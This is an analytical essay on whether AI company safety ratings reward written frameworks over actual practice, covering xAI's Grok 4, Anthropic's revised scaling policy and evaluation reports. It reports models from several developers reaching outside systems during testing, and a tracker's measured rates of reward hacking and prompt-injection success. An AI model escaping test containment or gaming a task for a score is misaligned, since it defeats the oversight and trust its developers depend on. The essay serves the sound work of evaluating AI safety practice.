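All five companies improved in these domains between July and December 2025. Anthropic gained almost half a point, although its overall score barely moved. Some of the improvement may reflect more generous grading by the larger panel. After December, xAI's average fell, and Google DeepMind's almost certainly did too. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, the letter grades FLI published in 2026 are too coarse to show whether the average rose or fell.

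## Whether the ratings reward paperwork over practice

A company can raise its grade between editions by publishing better documents. Critics suspect that the ratings reward documentation more than safe conduct, and the raters partly agree.

### Three versions of the charge

One complaint is that companies get credit for promises whether or not they keep them. Another is that they get credit for having a process whether or not it works. A third is that they can raise their scores just by writing more.

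Stelling and colleagues concede much of this about SaferAI's own ratings. They say they may "overrate Providers with detailed commitments and poor follow-through" because they take each safety framework at face value. They also check only whether a framework describes a process, so a company could score well for a capability threshold that is too high to identify a dangerous model before release, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the skill or independence to find anything. Semafor's explanation of a 100% score could nevertheless give readers the impression that SaferAI had checked what companies do.

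The Future of Life Institute calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", although 11 of the 37 indicators in its index are written promises. Sabina Nong, who led evidence collection for the index, told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that companies would "take back their promises more and more". A reader of AI Lab Watch had already made this complaint about security scores in 2024.

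As for writing more, Stelling and colleagues say that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputation. At the peer ceiling of 51%, a company that had only copied its rivals' best provisions would beat Anthropic by 17 points before it had tested a single model. (It could not honestly copy everything, since a few criteria ask for evidence that its measures work.)

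On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the most capable developers. They suggest that the leaders could learn from smaller companies, but also that smaller companies find ambitious documents easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry out what they write. G42, which had SaferAI's help with its framework, holds some of these top scores.

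### xAI and Grok 4

xAI provides the plainest case of an unkept promise. The company had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues use this as their own example of poor follow-through. They nevertheless gave xAI 75% for its commitment to tell the public about risks, a score that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft matched and nobody beat.

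SaferAI's 75% was for a new promise, because xAI's framework was still a draft when Grok 4 came out and SaferAI later graded the final version. One could defend the score on that basis, but a company that has just broken a promise has given outsiders a reason to doubt the next one, and SaferAI's method does not account for that.

SaferAI's three transparency criteria together make up 1.25% of the total, so cutting the 75% score to zero would lower xAI's 16% total by less than one point. SaferAI gives companies little credit for promising to disclose their results and deducts nothing if they fail to disclose them.

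SaferAI's score of 50% for xAI on "tone from the top", meaning its leaders' commitment to managing risk, is harder to defend. SaferAI based it partly on a sentence in xAI's framework saying that the company "seriously considers safety and security" as it develops its models. FLI found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Google DeepMind got only 10% on the same criterion, although FLI's reviewers graded it above xAI in all six domains.

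FLI's July 2025 edition came too early for reviewers to count Grok 4 against xAI. By July 2026, they had given xAI a D- for Risk Assessment. One complained of "gaping holes", including missing data on whether xAI's models could do AI research, and reviewers thought Grok 4 had got worse and showed worrying tendencies. FLI's reviewers can therefore lower a company's grade for what it does, though perhaps not until a later edition.

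### Anthropic's higher grade for a weaker promise

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. One of FLI's reviewers wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ in December 2025 to a B- in July 2026, the highest among the nine companies.

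The reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, praising its "definitions, thresholds, risk tiers, and threat modeling". They also gave credit for the Responsible Scaling Officer, outside checks on whether the company follows its procedures, and external reviews of its risk reports. The officer's post cannot explain the rise, because Anthropic created it in its first policy, but the risk reports and their external reviews are new.

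According to GovAI, Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the overall danger from its models and its reasons for continuing to develop and release them. The reports must cover models that only its own staff use, if these pose significantly more risk than the public ones. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

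However, Anthropic no longer commits to security that could stop a government from stealing its most dangerous models, and instead recommends this for the whole industry. It also dropped a promise to make a full safety case before its models could automate the work of a junior researcher. Version 3.0 requires independent review of a risk report only if Anthropic has removed significant parts of the report and the model is extremely capable. GovAI's writers conclude that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework".

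GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote this analysis, began with a negative view of the new policy and ended with a more positive one. They point out that a footnote to the old pledge let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

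If they are right, giving Anthropic high marks for the old pledge would have rewarded paperwork. FLI's panel described the pledge as unilateral, which overlooks the escape clause. But the pledge may still have restrained Anthropic. Williams and Freund accept that it made releasing a model without adequate protections more damaging to the company's reputation, and that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report would not provoke the same reaction as breaking a promise to pause.

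The rise in the grade may also have little to do with version 3.0:

- Because FLI rounds down, Anthropic's score may have risen by only a few hundredths of a point.
- The panel had changed since December.
- The reviewers could also draw on Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which probably came out too late for the previous edition.

FLI does not publish the scores needed to distinguish between these explanations. The reviewers' comments suggest that they disliked the loss of the pledge but valued the additions more. Under FLI's flexible weights, a company can give up its most important promise and make up the loss with several lesser ones. The same could happen under SaferAI's fixed weights, because its rule on pausing counts for only 3.25% of the total.

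### When test reports are paperwork too

System cards offer some evidence of practice, because companies use them to report tests they have already run. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman argued in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that this evidence is often inadequate. He examined reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic concluded that their models lacked certain dangerous capabilities. The companies rarely explained why the results supported that conclusion.

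OpenAI reported four biology tests of its model o3. The model did so well on one that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was only close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and it did not say what result would have led to a different conclusion.

Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its decision depended on. It had said of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that one biology test had become too easy to be useful for ruling out danger, but it did not repeat this warning when it reported on Claude 4.

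Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies were underestimating their models because their elicitation did not bring out the models' full ability. He gave these examples:

| Company | What it reported | What happened with different methods |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks | METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model |
| Google DeepMind | About 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability | About 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts |
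| Meta | 5% on one set of cyberattack tests | 100% when other researchers repeated the tests |

Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous cyberattack skills, but Meta's tests had not established this. Stein-Perlman said he had picked these cases because they were bad, so they show that serious errors happen but not how often. His complaint about missing explanations is better supported, because he checked the biology and cyberattack sections of the reports from all three leading companies.

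These faults also limit what a rater can learn from a system card. On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman gave Anthropic 44% for risk assessment in July 2025, a month after criticising its reports. No company reached 50%. He seems to have given partial credit for running and publishing tests that he thought Anthropic had interpreted badly.

FLI has indicators for elicitation and for independent review of test results, so its reviewers can take such problems into account. In 2026 they thought the leading companies documented their tests well. But they found that no company had run controlled trials of whether its current flagship model helps people cause harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+.

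*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), published four months after Stein-Perlman's article, compared recent reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and recommended that developers be more open where their reporting was still limited. His complaints were therefore not yet obsolete.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached outside systems while their developers were testing them. If the ratings measure how well companies control their models, one might expect earlier ratings to have indicated this risk.

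Broadly, all three ratings gave companies low marks for guarding against loss of control. Stelling and colleagues found that these protections were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%. Stein-Perlman gave no company more than 8% for preparing for models that subvert safety measures. FLI's reviewers gave none of the nine companies more than a D+ for Existential Safety and criticised how little companies had examined the risks of using new models internally.

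A warning that applies to almost every company does not help predict which ones will have an incident. None of the three raters has a separate item on whether a company properly isolates the models it is testing. FLI's indicator on controls for internal use comes closest. SaferAI's containment criteria mainly concern preventing someone from stealing a model's weights, or the model from copying them out.

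Developers differ in how much risk they are exposed to, so it would be unfair to call the rankings backwards just because these four companies hold the top four places in FLI's index. A company that tests very capable models on long tasks with many tools has more chances of an incident than one that hardly tests at all. FLI gave four of the other five companies an F for Risk Assessment, partly because they offered so little evidence of testing.

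Companies also differ in what they notice and disclose. Suppose one developer runs 10,000 tests and reports four break-ins, while another runs 500 tests and has one break-in that it never discovers. The first has the worse public record but the lower break-in rate, 1 in 2,500 against 1 in 500. To compare them, a rater would need to know how many tests each company ran, what its models could do and what access they had. The companies would also have to look for incidents equally hard and report them under the same rules.

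FLI's grades also do not reflect the July incidents, because it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before they became public. Its next edition could count them under the indicator for major incidents. The four companies might then lose marks partly because the incidents became public.

### What a written promise is good for

The best defence of grading documents is that outsiders can hold a company to a written promise. Critics can accuse xAI of breaking a promise over Grok 4 only because the promise was in writing. Stelling and colleagues likewise argue that an explicit limit on risk makes any later weakening visible. When they compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework, they could see that the newer one no longer named the company's oversight bodies.

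This argument supports grading promises, but it also implies that someone should check whether companies keep them. California has a reason to check, because SB 53 lets the state fine developers that violate their own frameworks. The frameworks must also cover models that developers use internally, and according to GovAI, the law requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

SB 53 became law only after xAI had released Grok 4. How well it can be enforced depends on how companies word their promises. It would be fairly easy to enforce a promise to publish test results with every major model, but almost impossible to show that a company had broken its word if it said only that it "may" share results.

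California can fine a company for breaking a promise in its framework but not for making a weak one, so the law could encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. SaferAI's scoring encourages firmer wording, because "we will" earns more than "we may", but it doesn't mark companies down for breaking their promises. The law and the rating work better together than separately. A company's lawyers may still worry more about a fine than about a few points in a nonprofit's rating, although the maximum of $1 million per violation is small for the largest developers.

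### Grades for documents and grades for conduct

FLI can also reply that two of its domains, Risk Assessment and Current Harms, are meant to look past promises to conduct and results. If the index mainly rewarded paperwork, one might expect companies with good frameworks to do much worse in these two domains. The July 2026 grades allow a rough test. The last column converts the two conduct grades into points and averages them.

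| Company | Safety Frameworks | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Average for conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B- | 2.50 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C | 2.15 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | 2.15 |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D- | 1.00 |
| xAI | D | D- | F | 0.35 |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | 0.85 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | 0.35 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | 0 |

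The companies rank in a similar order on both measures, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. xAI is the main exception, coming fifth for its framework but tying for seventh on conduct. It also came seventh overall, so its framework did not lift its overall rank above its rank on conduct.

This is some evidence against the charge, but less than the correlation suggests, because richer companies can afford both better documents and better testing. Reviewers who admire a company's framework may also grade its tests more generously, and the testing grades depend heavily on the kind of report that Stein-Perlman criticised. Current Harms is the more independent check, because outsiders run the benchmarks, and courts and journalists uncover many of the incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud beat Meta by a full grade point in that domain, although neither has published a framework.

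Even there, companies get some credit for what they write. One reviewer praised Anthropic's written limits on matters such as domestic surveillance as "good hard red lines". Nong told Krishan that these limits covered types of use instead of outcomes, while discussing reports that linked Anthropic's technology to an American strike on a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use would not break the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. If that is correct, Anthropic could have kept its written rule even if its model had contributed to the deaths of children.

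A rater could test the models instead of using company documents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, that does this with 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

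These results fit FLI's high grades for OpenAI and Anthropic and its low grade for xAI. Google DeepMind's results are more mixed. Two of its other models were the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers succeeded against these two models only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. A single grade for Google DeepMind's conduct, or a grade based on only one of its models, would hide this difference.

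Direct testing is also relevant to Mistral's objection, made to Axios, that FLI's approach penalises open models. Mistral argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on the power of a few companies. Anyone can test an open model without waiting for its developer to publish a report. But Gray Swan found open models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, and attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against one of Nvidia's open models. Although customers can add their own safety controls, many would need to add a lot of them.

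Model tests cannot replace the other evidence because they don't show whether a company would delay a dangerous release or protect an employee who spoke up. Gray Swan also has ties to the industry. It says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it is developing 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia.

### Whether ratings change what companies do

Even a rating based on documents could make companies safer if it led them to adopt better practices. Stelling and colleagues cite four works for their claim that companies often respond to public evaluation. Two are about how a company's social record affects recruitment, and one is about naming and shaming corporate offenders. The fourth is a 1997 study of sexual activity and contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian school pupils, which they must have cited by mistake.

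None of the four papers is about AI developers. The work on recruitment makes it plausible that ratings could influence AI companies through hiring, because these companies compete hard for researchers, some of whom care about safety. But a company could attract those researchers with either a better document or better conduct, so this evidence does little to answer the charge that the ratings reward paperwork over practice.

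FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He pointed out that more than half of them had answered it, after little or no interest at first. This is also weak evidence, because Tegmark has a stake in the index's success and the number of companies answering did not grow between the last two editions.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a different scheme in which university researchers score how much AI companies disclose, has a longer record. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gives average scores of 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The rise in 2024 would fit with companies responding to ratings, but the fall in 2025 suggests that any effect did not last. The researchers also added new indicators and companies in 2025, including xAI, which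 scored 14. Neither change in the average therefore reliably measures how companies reacted.

Companies' behavior after SaferAI's July 2025 ratings gives little support to the idea that they write their frameworks to score well. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks soon afterwards and could have raised their scores by following SaferAI's published suggestions. Instead, both weakened their wording, and neither raised its total score. Both scored higher on risk identification, which might reflect SaferAI's influence but could equally reflect the EU's new Code of Practice.

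There is no good evidence that the ratings have made any of these companies safer, and little evidence that companies are gaming them.

### Scoring whether companies keep their promises

The most direct remedy is to grade companies on whether they follow their frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, a 2024 GovAI paper by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F, for assessing how good a company's framework is and whether the company is likely to adhere to it. Stelling and colleagues say the paper did not apply these criteria to any company, and suggest that future work use model reports, case studies and interviews to compare companies' commitments with their practice.

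A rater could begin with promises that have dates attached, since these need the least judgement.

| Company | Promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Risk Report every three to six months | When each report appears |
| Anthropic | A yearly outside review of whether it follows its main procedures | Who did the review and what they found |
| G42 | A yearly external audit of compliance with its framework | Whether the company publishes the result |
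| Microsoft | New tests of its models at least every six months | The dates of published results |

Counting only the share of promises kept would favour companies that promise very little. A rater could avoid this by combining a promise's strength with the company's record:

credit = score for the promise × share of occasions on which the company kept it

If the score for a promise were multiplied by the share of times the company kept it, a company that scored 75% for a firm promise and kept it half the time would get 37.5%, while a company that scored 25% for a vague promise and always kept it would get 25%. xAI's 75% for public disclosure would have fallen to zero if only the release of Grok 4 had counted.

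Outsiders would still be unable to check many promises. Suppose a company has made 20 promises, of which outsiders can check 12, and has kept 9 of those 12. It has kept 75% of the promises that can be checked, but outsiders have confirmed only 45% of the full list. A rater should publish both figures, because if it published only the first, a company could improve its record by making its promises harder to check.

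SaferAI is well placed to do this, since it has already catalogued what twelve companies have promised. It would have to read system cards again, but only to check whether a company had done a particular thing. That would avoid most of the problems with fairness and inconsistent detail that led it to stop using them.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Some promises can only be checked by someone with access to the company. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of audit, which check whether a company followed its procedures, whether its protections work, and whether it assessed the risks correctly. An audit of procedures could show that a company skipped a promised test, but not that the test was too easy.

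SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% for external audit, although the version of the policy it graded promised outside review only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic has argued that broader external review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI replies that a commitment to work with such organisations would help to create them. Illinois's SB 315 may also create demand for them, since the Future of Life Institute reports that it requires independent audits. The institute's panel warned that these requirements will matter only if the state enforces them rigorously.

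Giving companies credit for audits can also reward paperwork. *Audit Cards* (2025), a study of published evaluation reports, found that most left out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the models. A rater who credits an audit without knowing these things is only rewarding the existence of a report. In 2026, FLI began asking companies about their financial ties to outside testers, which is a step towards solving this.

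An embedded evaluator, who works inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff, could see more than an auditor who visits once a year. Amodei proposed such evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to having them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi later described OpenAI's new evaluators as only "somewhat embedded".

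Such evaluators could have told raters whether xAI had run the tests for which it did not publish results, or how well a company isolates its models during testing. But long-term access can make evaluators dependent on the company's goodwill, particularly if it pays them or can end the arrangement. Raters should therefore give full credit only where evaluators can publish their findings without the company's approval. None of the twelve companies in SaferAI's paper had promised evaluators this freedom in its framework.
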